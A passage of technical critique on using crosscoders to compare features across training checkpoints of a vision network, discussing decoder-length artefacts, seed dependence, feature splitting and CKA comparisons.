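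The shared activations are a more serious concern. Suppose a feature responds equally to 100 dog photographs at the first checkpoint, but to only 50 of them at the last, with the same strength and direction. If the crosscoder gives the feature an activation of 1 on all 100 photographs, the decoder vector that best fits the last checkpoint is half as long as the one for the first checkpoint. The feature would seem to have weakened by half, when it had actually become more selective. A crosscoder could represent this correctly with two features, but a dictionary of 192 has little room for that. Minder and colleagues describe a similar limitation, that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now responds to different inputs.

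Matching features from separate dictionaries could help here, because a feature's activations can then differ between checkpoints. If a feature's vector shrinks in the crosscoder, but in the separate dictionaries it still fires as strongly and on fewer images, the feature has narrowed rather than faded.

### Variation between dictionaries

TopK reduces the problems that Minder and colleagues found, but Paulo and Belrose report that it also makes the dictionary depend more on its random seed. Masip and colleagues fitted only one crosscoder to each trained network, so the variation between their four seeds mixes differences between networks with differences between dictionaries. Fitting several crosscoders to the same network would separate the two. Masip and colleagues say they have not yet tested how sensitive their conclusions are to the crosscoder.

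Choosing the most important features may reduce this problem. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features with the largest effects tend to recur across seeds, though in much larger dictionaries than this one. Feature splitting could still affect the results, because one crosscoder might have a single feature for wheels while another has separate features for car wheels and truck wheels. The top five features for dogs and trucks would then cover different amounts of the same information, and their average length could change for different reasons.

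The gains in the earlier layers need a different check, because the penalty on decoder length tends to shorten vectors and is unlikely to explain why they grew. Activations may grow simply because training continues, especially without weight decay. A copy of the network that kept training on dogs and trucks would show how much growth to expect without a change of task. The five important features could also gain capacity as the other 187 lose it, since the total in a layer with 128 units can't exceed 128.

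These gains also don't necessarily contradict Ramasesh and colleagues. CKA ignores uniform growth, so an early layer could have a high CKA even if all its feature vectors became longer. Computing CKA on the same vision transformer and resetting its early blocks to their old weights would show whether the two results conflict.
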